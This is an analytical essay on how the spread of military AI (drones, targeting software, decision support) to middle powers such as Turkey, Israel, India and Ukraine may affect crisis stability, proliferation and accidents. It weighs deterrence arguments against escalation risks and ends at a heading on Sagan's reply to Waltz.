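# Military AI in the hands of middle powers: effects on crisis stability, proliferation and accidents

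## Middle powers, military AI and crisis stability

Military AI is software that armed forces use for tasks that once needed human judgement, such as recognising a tank in a video feed, steering a weapon through its last seconds of flight, sifting intelligence or advising a commander. Most research on it concerns the United States, China and Russia, but smaller states have it too. The Israeli army has used software to help draw up target lists in Gaza, Ukraine fields drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots, and Turkish companies sell armed drones to dozens of governments. Analysts disagree about how the spread of military AI affects the risk of war. Some expect wider access to deter attacks, because a weaker state that can defend itself is a less attractive target. Others expect more crises, more accidents, and the spread of weapons to states and armed groups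 that nobody can restrain. Still others think the effect depends on which state adopts the technology and how it uses it.

The argument runs on several terms that writers on the subject define differently or leave undefined. "Middle power" is the worst of them.

### Which states count as middle powers

A middle power is a state below the great powers (here the United States, China and Russia) with substantial military, economic or diplomatic weight. The Spanish Institute for Strategic Studies (2026), drawing on a Carnegie Endowment study by Stewart Patrick, notes that scholars have not agreed on a definition, thresholds or a list of members. Politicians took up the term in early 2026, after the Canadian prime minister Mark Carney urged middle powers to band together in a speech at Davos, but its meaning has not become clearer.

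Lists of middle powers differ significantly. Vision of Humanity's *Global Peace Index 2026 Report* (2026) ranks states by the size of their economies, their military spending and their influence over other governments. It identifies two superpowers, seven great powers and 16 middle powers. The middle powers include Turkey, Israel, South Korea, Ukraine, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Australia. India, Japan, Britain, France and Germany rank as great powers alongside Russia, while Pakistan and Iran do not qualify as middle powers. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Role of Middle Powers in the Global Disorder* counts India, Japan and European countries as middle powers.

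India is the hardest country to classify. The economist Ajay Shah calls it "the world's largest middle power" (Shah (2026), in *India's middle-power dilemma*), which is accurate but a little odd for a country with nuclear weapons and more people than China. It is still reasonable to count India as a middle power in military AI, because it buys much of its advanced equipment from the United States, Russia, Israel and Europe, and its choices therefore depend on what others will sell. A similar argument applies to Japan and the larger European states, which are rich but rely partly on technology that American firms control.

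On this broad reading, the states that matter most differ widely, so the same technology is unlikely to have the same effect in all of them. Turkey is a leading exporter of armed drones. Israel and Ukraine have used AI heavily in war. Iran supplies drones to allied armed groups, and in 2026 machine vision helped to find its missile launchers during an American and Israeli campaign against it. India and Pakistan are nuclear-armed neighbours, and both import drones. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates buy from rival suppliers. South Korea makes memory chips that AI systems everywhere need. Japan and Australia develop military technology with allies, while Britain, France and Germany have arms industries large enough to attempt much of this work themselves.

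### Three kinds of military AI

"AI" is also hard to define. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) defines it as machines doing tasks that people used to believe required human intelligence, and notes that what counts as AI changes over time. Researchers once thought that a computer able to win at chess would be intelligent, but when one won, they called it a program. Naming the job that the software does is safer, and three jobs cover most of what middle powers now have.

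Autonomy in weapons is software that steers a weapon, finds a target or carries out an attack with no person directing each step. An uncrewed system, meaning any vehicle or aircraft with nobody on board, is not necessarily autonomous, because a person may control it by radio throughout. A loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it, may leave the choice of target to a person or to a computer. The Ukrainian Saker Scout drone can recognise 64 categories of Russian equipment, according to Vision of Humanity, and can still strike after losing its satellite navigation or its radio link. Russia's V2U loitering munition, which carries a commercial Nvidia chip, goes further by selecting targets with no link to an operator once it is in the air.

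Intelligence and targeting software identifies potential targets for people to attack. Israel's Gospel system produced about 100 targets a day, according to a former Israeli chief of staff, where analysts had previously produced around 50 a year. A second Israeli system, Lavender, marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Reporters found that operators spent around 20 seconds on each name before approving a bombing, although internal tests had put the error rate at about one in ten. This raises concerns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, though haste or orders from above could also explain the 20 seconds. Intelligence software also has less lethal uses, such as border surveillance. By 2023, the Indian army had placed more than 140 AI-based surveillance systems along its borders with China and Pakistan, according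 to Soliman (2025), in *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion*.

A decision-support system informs or advises a commander but does not itself use force. Strictly, that definition also covers targeting software such as Lavender. In a narrower sense, people use targeting software to learn what is out there and whether it is hostile, and decision support to choose what to do about it. The designers of Germany's Uranos project, an example of decision support in this narrower sense, want it to combine data from radars, drones, cameras and satellites, warn of threats and recommend actions, while leaving the final decision to a human commander.

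A state can have any of these systems without the others, and their errors affect different levels of command. A recognition error in a drone can kill the wrong people at the front, while bad advice from a planning tool can reach someone with the power to start a war.

### How middle powers get access

Access means the ability to use a military AI capability, whether a state buys, borrows or copies it, develops it with partners, or builds it at home. Cai and Zhang (2025), two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, give the fullest account of these routes in *Unintended Beneficiaries of Military AI*. They first explain why AI should spread more easily than nuclear weapons or guided missiles did. The same methods serve many purposes, so a state that has mastered image recognition for drones can apply it to patrol boats. Civilian and military versions use the same chips and much of the same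 code, and a trained model costs almost nothing to copy.

Their last reason also partly supports the opposite conclusion. Military AI depends on local data. Singapore had to collect its own recordings of drones flying among tower blocks to train its counter-drone software, and those recordings are of little use to anyone else. Cai and Zhang treat such data as an asset for smaller states, which it is, since a great power may want to trade for it. But the need for local data is also a burden. A model is easy to copy, but the copy may work badly in another country's mountains or against another country's camouflage, so having the file does not guarantee a state the capability.

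They sort states into five patterns, according to their technical capacity and how closely they align with a great power.

The first pattern is co-development with an ally. Boeing's Australian arm, the Australian defence science agency and the US Air Force's research laboratory together wrote the software for Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed ones. Allies still withhold some technology. Japan first chose the American firm Lockheed Martin to help with its next fighter, found the company reluctant to share stealth technology, and in 2022 joined Britain and Italy instead.

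Pakistan and the Emirates are examples of transfer, in which a state buys finished systems from whoever will sell them and adapts them at home. In 2018 Pakistan agreed to co-produce a Chinese drone, the Wing Loong II, at its own aircraft works. It bought five Chinese CH-4 combat drones in 2021 and ten more in 2024, and has also bought Turkish Anka drones. The Emirates merged its defence firms into a single group, EDGE, in 2019, and now sells drones and surveillance systems to other countries in the Middle East and Africa. These sales are onward proliferation, in which a state that acquired a capability passes it to other states or armed groups.

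Hedging looks similar but has a political purpose, which is to avoid depending on any one supplier. India buys American MQ-9B drones and Israeli counter-drone systems, maintains ties with Russia and is developing its own stealth drone, the Ghatak. This leaves India with equipment that does not easily work together, on top of long delays in its domestic projects.

The Netherlands and South Korea control bottlenecks in the supply chain for AI chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, hold over 90 per cent of the market for the fast memory that AI chips need, according to Cai and Zhang. This control gives a state bargaining power, including some protection against others shutting it out, but it is hardly a route to military AI, since neither product is itself a military AI system.

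France and Germany are trying to develop the technology independently, though even they need partners. France set up a military AI agency in 2024 that is to employ 300 people. The two countries are also working with Spain on a combat aircraft that would direct uncrewed wingmen, but the project has run into delays and cost overruns.

The scheme describes motives well, but it has large gaps in the states it covers. Turkey, Israel, Ukraine, Iran and Britain are all missing, and the first four have some of the most relevant combat experience. Turkey would also be hard to place. Cai and Zhang themselves say its drone industry relied on commercial parts and open-source software and improved its products with battlefield data, which means Turkey moved from transfer to independent development within a couple of decades. Ukraine has more than 500 domestic drone makers but could not fight without foreign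 help. Because states combine these routes and move between them, the five patterns are probably better read as things states do than as kinds of state.

### How far access has spread

The available counts are of drones. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) reports that 40 states used them in 2023, up from 16 in 2018, and that the number of armed groups using them grew even faster. Its figures come from the conflict-monitoring project ACLED and the Institute for Economics and Peace. Vision of Humanity, the institute's publishing arm, reports that the number of states with a recorded drone strike rose by more than 200 per cent between 2018 and 2025, which would mean more than 48 states if the starting point is still 16.

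Exports follow the same pattern. Baykar (2026), the Turkish maker of the Bayraktar TB2 armed drone, reported export contracts with 37 countries in January 2026 and export revenue of $2.2 billion for 2025. By May the total had reached 39 countries, according to Al Defaiya's *EDGE, Baykar Sign Two Agreements at SAHA 2026* (2026). Of these, 36 were customers for the TB2 and 16 for the Akinci, a second combat drone, so most Akinci customers must also have bought the TB2. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish drones enter fleets across Arab states* reports that Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Egypt, Tunisia, Algeria and Morocco have all acquired Turkish armed drones. In May 2026 Indonesia agreed to buy 12 of Baykar's next-generation Kizilelma uncrewed combat aircraft, with options for up to 48 more. Al-Monitor (2026) gives 2028 as the date of first delivery.

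However, counting export agreements overstates how many states can fight with these aircraft, perhaps by a factor of two or more. When the TB2 had export agreements with 35 countries, Soliman put the number operating it at "over a dozen". Delivery time explains some of the gap. These figures also don't show how many states have targeting software or decision support, since selling those may involve no visible equipment.

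### What crisis stability means

A crisis is stable when neither side has reason to attack first for fear of being attacked. Two governments can hate each other and be in a stable crisis, as long as both are better off waiting.

An example with invented numbers shows what the condition depends on. Suppose a state loses nothing if peace holds, 40 if it strikes first (its rival will hit back, soldiers will die and allies will be angry), and 100 if it is struck first. If the state waits, its expected loss is 100 multiplied by the chance that its rival attacks, so waiting and striking are equally bad when that chance is 40 per cent. Above 40 per cent, even a state that wanted only peace would do better to strike.

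If a state would lose 100 by being struck and 40 by striking first, it does better to strike once it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 40 per cent. If uncrewed aircraft and faster targeting cut the loss from striking first to 20, that threshold drops to 20 per cent, and a much weaker suspicion is enough to start a war. If AI instead improves air defence and halves the loss from being struck, while the loss from striking first stays at 40, the threshold rises to 80 per cent.

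| Invented case | Striking first | Being struck first | State strikes if it puts the chance of attack above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −40 | −100 | 40% |
| AI makes a first strike cheaper | −20 | −100 | 20% |
| Better defences soften the blow | −40 | −50 | 80% |

In each row, the threshold is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first. When the two losses are equal, the threshold is 100 per cent, and even a government certain of attack does no better by striking first. Low thresholds are also dangerous because each side knows about the other's. A government that believes its rival will strike at a 20 per cent suspicion has good reason to raise its own estimate of the chance of attack. The rival can reason the same way, so a modest worry can grow past both thresholds even though neither side wants a war.

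A single capability can change both costs. Horowitz describes how drones and pattern-recognition software might let a state track its rival's mobile missile launchers almost in real time. The cost of striking first falls for the state doing the tracking, because fewer of its rival's missiles would survive to be fired back. If the rival can track launchers too, the cost of being struck first rises. If those costs are 20 and 125, the threshold falls to 16 per cent. The underlying issue is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. The cost of striking first remains ruinous as long as both sides are sure they have this capability.

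The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. Much of the dispute over military AI is about whether it favours attack or defence. Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, rather than by threatening punishment afterwards. Good air defences deter attacks as well as limiting the damage from them, since a rival that expects its strike to fail has less reason to launch it.

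The model is heavily simplified. No one knows what the real losses would be for any pair of states, and leaders in a crisis do not make this calculation. The model takes the estimated chance of attack as given, although AI could change that estimate too, by supplying better information or a false alarm. Most importantly, the state in the example gains nothing from winning, whereas many wars begin because one side wants something.

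### Deliberate war, inadvertent escalation and accident

That last case is deliberate war, in which a government decides that fighting serves its aims better than the alternatives. Stability in the sense above does not rule this out. Horowitz likewise defines a stable situation as one in which war happens only if somebody intends it.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side's deliberate act intensifies a conflict through effects or meanings that side did not intend. It can happen even when the equipment works and the operation goes as planned. The standard concern is submarine hunting. A navy may use AI to track enemy submarines only to protect its own ships. But if some of those submarines carry nuclear missiles, the enemy may conclude that it is about to lose its means of retaliation and should act while it still can.

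An accident is an unintended harmful event caused by a system's failure, its misuse or its interaction with people and other systems. In the best-known near miss, in 1983, the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. The system did not use machine learning, but the fear about AI is that a future officer would put more trust in a more capable system and pass a false warning on.

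The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Stronger defences may deter a government that is planning an attack, but they do nothing about a false alarm. Confidence-building measures, usually voluntary steps such as notifying a rival of tests or keeping a hotline open, can clear up a misreading but will not stop an aggressor. In practice, deliberate acts and accidents are hard to tell apart, because a state whose drone crosses a border can always call it a malfunction, and its neighbour will have trouble checking.

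### Why drones stand in for AI, and where they fail to

Horowitz concedes that there is not yet enough evidence to assess AI's effect on strategic stability empirically, so researchers who want evidence from real wars tend to study drones instead. Drones are a reasonable substitute up to a point, because they have spread to middle powers and monitors log their strikes. They also share some traits with AI weapons, in that many are cheap and losing one does not mean losing a pilot. Much of the AI is also going into drones. Baykar (2026) advertises "autonomous swarm operations and target detection" by its aircraft in an October 2026 exercise.

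Evidence from remotely piloted drones applies to autonomous ones when an argument depends on a trait they share. One such argument is that leaders send aircraft across a border more readily when no pilot can die, and remotely piloted drones are as good a test of it as autonomous ones would be. They can't test whether software misidentifies targets or whether machine advice rushes commanders into bad decisions, because human pilots identified the targets and commanders made their decisions without machine advice.

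Writers on military AI often blur the line between drones and AI. Soliman calls the TB2 drone an autonomous system, though a crew on the ground flies it and releases its weapons. Cai and Zhang attribute Azerbaijan's 2020 victory over Armenia in Nagorno-Karabakh to drone swarms with AI-driven target recognition. But Schwartz and colleagues report that Azerbaijan converted old crop dusters into drones and used them to tempt Armenian air defences into switching on, so that its forces could find and destroy those defences. Because this tactic needed no machine learning, the war is better evidence of what drones and good tactics can do for a middle power than of what AI can do.

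The war between Russia and Ukraine also dominates the record. Vision of Humanity attributes roughly four in five of the drone strikes recorded worldwide since 2018 to that war, so any global trend mostly reflects a single conflict, in which one of the two sides is a great power. The number of deaths per strike also varies widely. Ukraine accounts for almost half of all recorded strikes and 16.5 per cent of the deaths, while Palestine accounts for 2.6 per cent of the strikes and 22 per cent of the deaths, or about 25 times as many deaths per strike.

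Targeting and planning software barely shows up in such data. A count of drone strikes misses cases in which Lavender supplied a name and a crewed jet dropped the bomb. A list of strikes also leaves out every crisis in which nobody fired. If drones or AI have ever led a government to call off an attack, the evidence would be in that government's papers, not in ACLED.

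## The case that wider access makes war less likely

When France set up its military AI agency in March 2024, the defence minister, Sébastien Lecornu, compared AI with the atomic bomb. It would change how countries wage war, Lecornu said, but it might also help them to avoid it. Cai and Zhang, who report the remark, take it as a sign of how closely France links AI to its independence. Analysts rarely put the hope so boldly, but several of them defend parts of it, and the parts add up to an argument:

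1. Governments are less likely to attack when they doubt that they can win quickly, and military AI lets weaker states create that doubt.
2. A state with several suppliers, or one that makes something others need, is harder for any single power to coerce.
3. Cheap, constant surveillance lets rivals see that no attack is coming, and makes a surprise attack harder to prepare.
4. Faster warning gives leaders more time to think, and machines make some mistakes less often than tired or frightened people do.
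5. So war should become less likely as more states get military AI.

Cai and Zhang's own claim is weaker than the last line. They think the spread of military AI has both steadying and unsettling effects, and that the balance depends on whether institutions and rules keep up.

The claims in this list about people are fairly safe, since leaders do prefer wars they expect to win and most think better with more time. The claims about the technology and its use need evidence: that AI helps the defender more than the attacker, that states nobody can coerce won't use their freedom to start wars, that rivals use surveillance to check on each other rather than to pick targets, and that warning software is accurate enough to rely on.

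### Making a quick victory unlikely

The state in the earlier example struck only because it feared an attack. A government that wants to gain something by war instead weighs its expected gains against its expected losses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it values a piece of territory at 100, expects to lose 30 by fighting, and puts its chance of winning at 60 per cent. Its expected gain is 60 and its expected loss is 30, so attacking looks worthwhile. If the defender's drones and targeting software cut the chance of winning to 40 per cent and raise the expected loss to 50, the attacker expects to end up 10 worse off and should not attack. This is called deterrence by denial.

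Cai and Zhang apply this reasoning to great powers. They argue that large military interventions become more expensive as more regional powers acquire AI-driven weapons that can keep outside forces at a distance. In their view, a small state could cause enough losses and uncertainty to make a great power's leaders more careful, though they don't claim it could defeat the great power. Their main example is cheap drones in the Middle East, which wear down American control of the air by forcing the United States to use up costly interceptors. One of their sources, a news report on the Houthi attacks in the Red Sea, compares a $2,000 drone with a $2 million missile fired to stop it.

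However, states sometimes intervene even when doing so is expensive. The United States bombed the Houthis, and Iran's large stock of drones did not prevent the American and Israeli campaign of 2026. These cases suggest that the deterrent effect is modest when a great power cares enough about the outcome, but they don't refute the argument, since other interventions may have been deterred.

Restraining great powers also does not necessarily make war less likely. Fear of American intervention helps keep some regional powers from attacking their neighbours, and a state that can hold off American forces has less to fear. Drones can also help an attacker directly, as they helped Azerbaijan retake territory in 2020. The case for wider access therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, which has to be judged from the battlefield evidence.

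### More suppliers, less coercion

A state with only one supplier can lose its spare parts and software updates when it displeases that supplier. India spreads its purchases among the United States, Israel and Russia, so none of them can easily dictate its policy. Cai and Zhang infer that great powers will have to bargain for loyalty instead of commanding it, and that this will make them somewhat less adventurous.

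They make a similar argument about the supply of chips. To cut China off from the most advanced chips, the United States needs the Netherlands to restrict exports of chip-making machines and South Korea to limit exports of memory, and both countries have interests of their own. The Dutch government barred exports of the most advanced machines but kept licensing older ones until 2023–24. South Korea negotiated temporary exemptions for its companies' factories in China. These were real concessions, but Washington still got its ban on the most advanced machines. Mutual dependence therefore seems to have slowed US coercion and forced compromises without stopping it.

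Soliman claims more broadly that a varied set of capable states can steady the international system by forming flexible coalitions, balancing competing interests and restraining powers that act alone. Soliman offers little evidence for this and mainly argues that middle powers should help write the rules for military AI. A country can do that without owning autonomous drones, so the argument doesn't clearly support spreading the weapons.

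The larger difficulty is that coercion sometimes keeps the peace. A supplier that can cut off a client's ammunition can bully it, but can also stop it from starting or continuing a war. A state with three suppliers escapes both kinds of pressure.

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, the best-known optimist about the spread of nuclear weapons, nevertheless argued that a world with two dominant powers tends to be more peaceful than a world with many (Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*). With many powers, leaders can't be sure who will side with whom, and they misjudge the strength of opposing coalitions more easily than that of a single rival. Waltz could welcome new nuclear states partly because none would catch up with the United States or the Soviet Union. Cai and Zhang, by contrast, expect military AI to produce a "quasi-multipolar security order", which by Waltz's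 reasoning would make war more likely.

### Watching the border

Armies on a disputed border have to guess what the other side is doing, and they may overestimate or underestimate the threat. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016), in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, argue that surveillance drones could make some of these disputes more stable. Drones supply information in real time, at lower cost than crewed aircraft and without risking a pilot, which matters most to countries that lack America's other means of surveillance. A government that can see its rival's tanks in their depots has less reason to panic. An attacker that needs surprise may abandon its plan if it learns that the other side will see the tanks leave.

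*Deterrence by Detection* (Mahnken, Sharp and Kim, 2020) builds a detailed proposal on the point about surprise. The United States and its allies would watch China and Russia with 92 existing long-endurance drones, half in the western Pacific and half in Europe, at an operating cost of about $1.4 billion a year. The aim is to prevent a fait accompli, a land grab that is over before anyone can respond. The drones would not be stealthy, because the plan works only if the other side knows it is being watched. Any attempt to interfere with them would itself be evidence of hostile intent. Allies would supply some of the aircraft, so middle powers could do some of the surveillance. The plan is plausible, but the paper does not test it.

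A simple calculation shows when surveillance helps. The state in the earlier example does better to strike once it puts the chance of being attacked above 40 per cent. Suppose its surveillance detects 90 per cent of preparations for an attack, but also raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when the rival isn't preparing one.

| Estimated chance of attack before looking | After a quiet picture | After an alarm |
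|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 30% | about 5% | 79% |

The state that began at 50 per cent was about to strike, but it waits if surveillance shows nothing alarming. The state that began at 30 per cent was going to wait anyway, so only an alarm can change its decision, and even a false one pushes it well past 40 per cent. Surveillance can therefore hold back a state that was about to strike, but it can also push a state that would have waited towards striking. A government can avoid this risk by answering an alarm with reinforcements instead of an attack, which is the kind of response Horowitz and colleagues have in mind.

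Their argument has two other limits. First, it depends on the enemy's intentions. *Researcher illustrates impact of drone usage in areas of conflict* (Disanto, 2016), a summary of their research, says that less uncertainty could promote peace if those intentions are benign. If the enemy is planning an attack, a clear view only confirms the fear. Second, slow drones are easy to shoot down. In an interview for CISAC's *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*, Fuhrmann called them "mostly unhelpful" for deterring other governments, though useful along contested borders where they are less exposed to air defences.

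The war in Ukraine is hard to reconcile with the surveillance argument. Russia invaded in 2022 even though international monitors had flown drones over the front line in the Donbas for years and the United States had spent months publicising much of what it knew about the Russian build-up. Surveillance may even have helped Russia prepare. Finabel (2025), an organisation of European armies, cites evidence that Russia had tried to collect images of Ukraine's critical infrastructure before the invasion to plan later strikes. India and Pakistan also fought in May 2025, across a border where, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Strategic Use of Drones in Pakistan–India Irregular Warfare*, both now fly drones constantly.

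Nearly all of this concerns cameras, which both remotely piloted and autonomous drones carry. AI matters because someone has to review the images, and software that can pick out a column of tanks would let a state with few analysts watch a long border. The rate of false alarms would then depend on the software.

### Buying time

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz sets out the argument about early warning for nuclear-armed states. Faster missiles leave less time between launch and impact, and software that recognises a launch sooner would give leaders some of that time back. If a missile is ten minutes away, for example, cutting the time needed to detect and confirm the launch from four minutes to one leaves nine minutes for the decision instead of six. Horowitz borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, instinctive judgement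 and slower, deliberate thought. Extra minutes make deliberate thought more likely, which raises the chance that somebody notices a false warning. The same reasoning applies, with lower stakes, to a middle power without nuclear weapons that is trying to decide whether the aircraft on its radar are bombers.

Horowitz also points out that tired, angry or undertrained people make errors in war that cost lives, so handing some of their work to software might help. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that the software doesn't have to be perfect, only better than the human procedures it would support or replace.

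That is the right comparison, but it is hard to make for nuclear warning. Developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, as Horowitz acknowledges, because there are almost no real ones. Nobody would know how well it handled a real attack until one came. Machine errors may also be harder to catch than human ones. A tired officer misreads one screen, but faulty software installed at every radar station can make the same mistake at all of them, and their agreement would look like confirmation. The extra minutes also help little if commanders use them to act sooner.

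### Waltz's argument about the bomb

Lecornu's comparison with the atomic bomb has a serious academic precedent. Waltz argued in 1981 that the slow spread of nuclear weapons would make the world more peaceful, mainly because leaders take more care when they could lose everything through a mistake. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s because they expected an easy victory. Kennedy and Khrushchev were far more careful during the Cuban missile crisis because neither could expect one.

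According to Waltz, a small nuclear force is enough to deter a rival, because the rival only has to believe that a few warheads would survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Even in 1962, American air commanders would promise to destroy only 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Waltz expected new nuclear states to be at least as cautious as the old ones, because they would be weak and have a lot to lose. The political scientist Scott Sagan disagreed, and the two set out their positions in a joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*.

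Most of this does not apply to AI. Waltz argued that nuclear deterrence works because everybody knows the damage would be enormous. Leaders facing a conventional war are unsure whether they will win, but they expect their countries to survive even a defeat. Waltz thought that only uncertainty about survival, which nuclear weapons create, reliably prevents wars. This is a problem for Cai and Zhang's argument that regional powers can restrain great powers by creating uncertainty and losses. Drones and targeting software create plenty of both, but seldom on a scale that threatens a great power's survival.

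AI is also hard to detect. A rough count of warheads is enough to deter, since it makes little difference whether an attacker would lose two cities or ten. Cai and Zhang note that nuclear programmes need large facilities that leave detectable traces, while a state can acquire AI through downloads and rented computing power. A capability can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. The owner could announce it, but announcements are easy to fake, and a convincing demonstration would help the rival prepare a defence. Drones already used in war are a partial exception, because buyers and enemies have seen what they can do.

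Even a capability that everyone has seen may not keep its value. Waltz observed that one side's missiles do not become useless when the other side builds better ones, because missiles don't have to fight each other. Battleships did have to fight each other, and the British Dreadnought made older ones obsolete in 1906. Military AI is more like the battleship, because drones face jammers and counter-drone software, and a new version of either can change which side has the advantage. Two governments can then each believe they are ahead, a kind of miscalculation that Waltz regarded as a major cause of conventional wars.

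Waltz's argument also depends on nuclear weapons spreading slowly, so that states have time to learn to live with them. He preferred gradual spread to none, but thought that rapid spread might be destabilising. In 1981, after 35 years of nuclear weapons, he counted seven nuclear states, including India and Israel. There are still only nine (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, 2026). By comparison, the number of states using drones more than doubled in the five years to 2023.

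The part of Waltz's argument about defence applies best to military AI. Waltz described a "defensive ideal" in which defences are so obviously strong that nobody tries to overcome them. A rival only has to see that an attack would fail, so no catastrophe is required. AI-assisted air defences might move some middle powers closer to that ideal, if the defences work and potential attackers know it.

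AI could also support nuclear deterrence. Horowitz suggests that uncrewed aircraft or submarines able to stay out for months could make a small nuclear force harder to destroy, although most governments would hesitate to arm uncrewed vehicles with nuclear weapons. If they were willing to, AI would strengthen the ability to retaliate, which Waltz's argument depends on, but only for the few middle powers that already have nuclear weapons.

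## The case that wider access raises the danger

Waltz expected governments with dangerous weapons to look after them and to think hard before using them. Pessimists about military AI doubt that this will hold for weapons that react faster than people can and that many more states can obtain. In its strongest form, their argument goes like this:

1. Autonomy is mostly software, which is easy to copy, buy or steal, so once one state has it, its rivals soon will too.
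2. When both sides have fast weapons, each will let software decide when to fire, because a person would be too slow.
3. Nobody can predict how two rival systems will react to each other, and a clash between them could grow before anyone stops it.
4. Rivals can't see how good each other's software is, so both may expect to win a war and refuse to compromise.
5. Middle powers are badly placed to cope, because many have hostile neighbours close by, poor communications with them and little experience of the technology.
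6. So crises, accidents and wars become more likely as more states get military AI.

Wider access to military AI could lead to war in two ways. Machines might start a fight that no government ordered, or governments might choose to fight because they have misjudged each other. Anyone who argues that wider access does not raise the danger has to address both.

### When autonomous weapons meet

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) examines weapons that, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Altmann and Sauer expect these weapons to spread easily because civilian firms are developing much of the technology. The laser sensors used in self-driving cars, for example, fell in price from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Altmann and Sauer also thought that a state able to build a remotely piloted armed drone could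 already, in 2017, make it fire whenever a simple program recognised a pattern.

In one scenario, two states in a crisis station swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other. Each swarm's software has to respond to signs of attack within a split second, since a swarm that waits may not survive. One swarm's sensors mistake a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket, and it swerves or fires. The other swarm detects the sudden move and counter-attacks. By the time an officer has looked at a screen, the two states are fighting. Neither army could have found the problem in testing, because neither had the other's software to test against.

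The evidence for such runaway reactions comes from commerce. In 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs were responding to each other. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped drive down American share prices until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. Two hostile armies have no shared authority that could halt their systems in the same way.

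These cases show that programs can provoke each other, but not how often weapons would. Trading programs have standing permission to trade, whereas a swarm would counter-attack without orders only if its owner had given it permission before any war began. That is a big risk for a government to take, but Altmann and Sauer think competition will push governments to take it. They quote Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, and would delegate authority only in fields too fast for human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But Work conceded that this restraint might not last against a rival more willing to delegate.

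They also expect swarms to tempt governments into deliberate attacks. Swarms put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, could be cheap, and are hard to stop when they come from many directions at once. None of these features is decisive alone, but together they give an advantage to whoever strikes first.

Altmann and Sauer conclude that autonomous weapons will probably set off an arms race and make crises less stable, and that governments should ban them. They add that the escalation they describe requires both sides to have the weapons, so in any rivalry a clash between machines becomes possible only when the second state acquires them. A rivalry in which only one state has them carries a different danger, because that state may attack.

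### The fear of losing quickly

In *When Speed Kills*, Horowitz (2019) examines two features of the same weapons, greater speed and reduced human control over battle. Horowitz pointed out, in remarks included in NTI's *Risky Business*, that fighting at machine speed may bring a faster victory but can also bring a faster defeat. The danger comes from leaders' fear of such a defeat, so it can arise even when every system works as intended.

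Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe how fear of a fast attack could raise the danger between nuclear-armed states. A government worries that enemy forces will move so fast that it will be beaten before it understands what is happening, so it puts its forces on higher alert, lets field commanders fire without asking, or plans to strike first. Its rival then has more reason to do the same. Faster reactions might help a state if it alone adopted them, but they are more dangerous when both states do.

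A middle power without nuclear weapons could make the same choices with ordinary missiles. If the state in the earlier example comes to believe that it would lose 160 instead of 100 in a machine-speed attack, its threshold for striking first falls from 40 per cent to 25 per cent.

Horowitz is more cautious about the overall effect than Altmann and Sauer. *When Speed Kills* stresses how uncertain the subject is, because nobody knows what military AI will be able to do and its programming is opaque. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green say it "remains to be seen" whether automation will help or harm nuclear stability, though they consider the potential risks large. They also suggest that AI might narrow the gap in conventional strength between nuclear-armed rivals, which would reduce the weaker one's need to threaten nuclear war.

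### Less room for error between neighbours

During the Cold War, sunlight reflected off clouds and a training tape loaded by mistake each produced false warnings of nuclear attack. People had time to check them because, as Altmann and Sauer note, missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow also had a hotline.

Some middle powers have much less time. Seoul is roughly 50 kilometres from the border with North Korea, and a missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour would cover that in a little over three minutes. A propeller drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour would need about 17 minutes, and many of the drones now spreading are this slow. Israel and Iran are about 1,000 kilometres apart, which the same drone would take more than five hours to cover. Short distances are therefore a problem mainly between neighbours that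 have fast missiles, or small drones they can launch from near the border.

Active territorial disputes make false alarms more likely. Indian and Pakistani forces face each other across a disputed land border every day, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union never had one. With each patrol or surveillance flight, software may mistake something routine for an attack.

Communication between rival states varies more than the pessimists assume. India and Pakistan have a military hotline, while Israel and Iran have had no diplomatic relations since 1979. A hotline can't interrupt a clash that lasts seconds, but it can help prevent another.

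The systems may also be less mature. Altmann and Sauer expect less scrupulous states to field crude autonomous weapons that a professional military would reject as unreliable. A buyer may also lack the local data and engineers to test whether an imported system works on its own terrain. This worry applies much less to experienced middle powers such as Israel, France and South Korea. The most worrying pairs of states are close together, hostile and barely in contact, with at least one new to the technology. That is an inference from geography and Cold War history, and it gives no estimate of how often false alarms will occur.

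### Sagan's reply to Waltz

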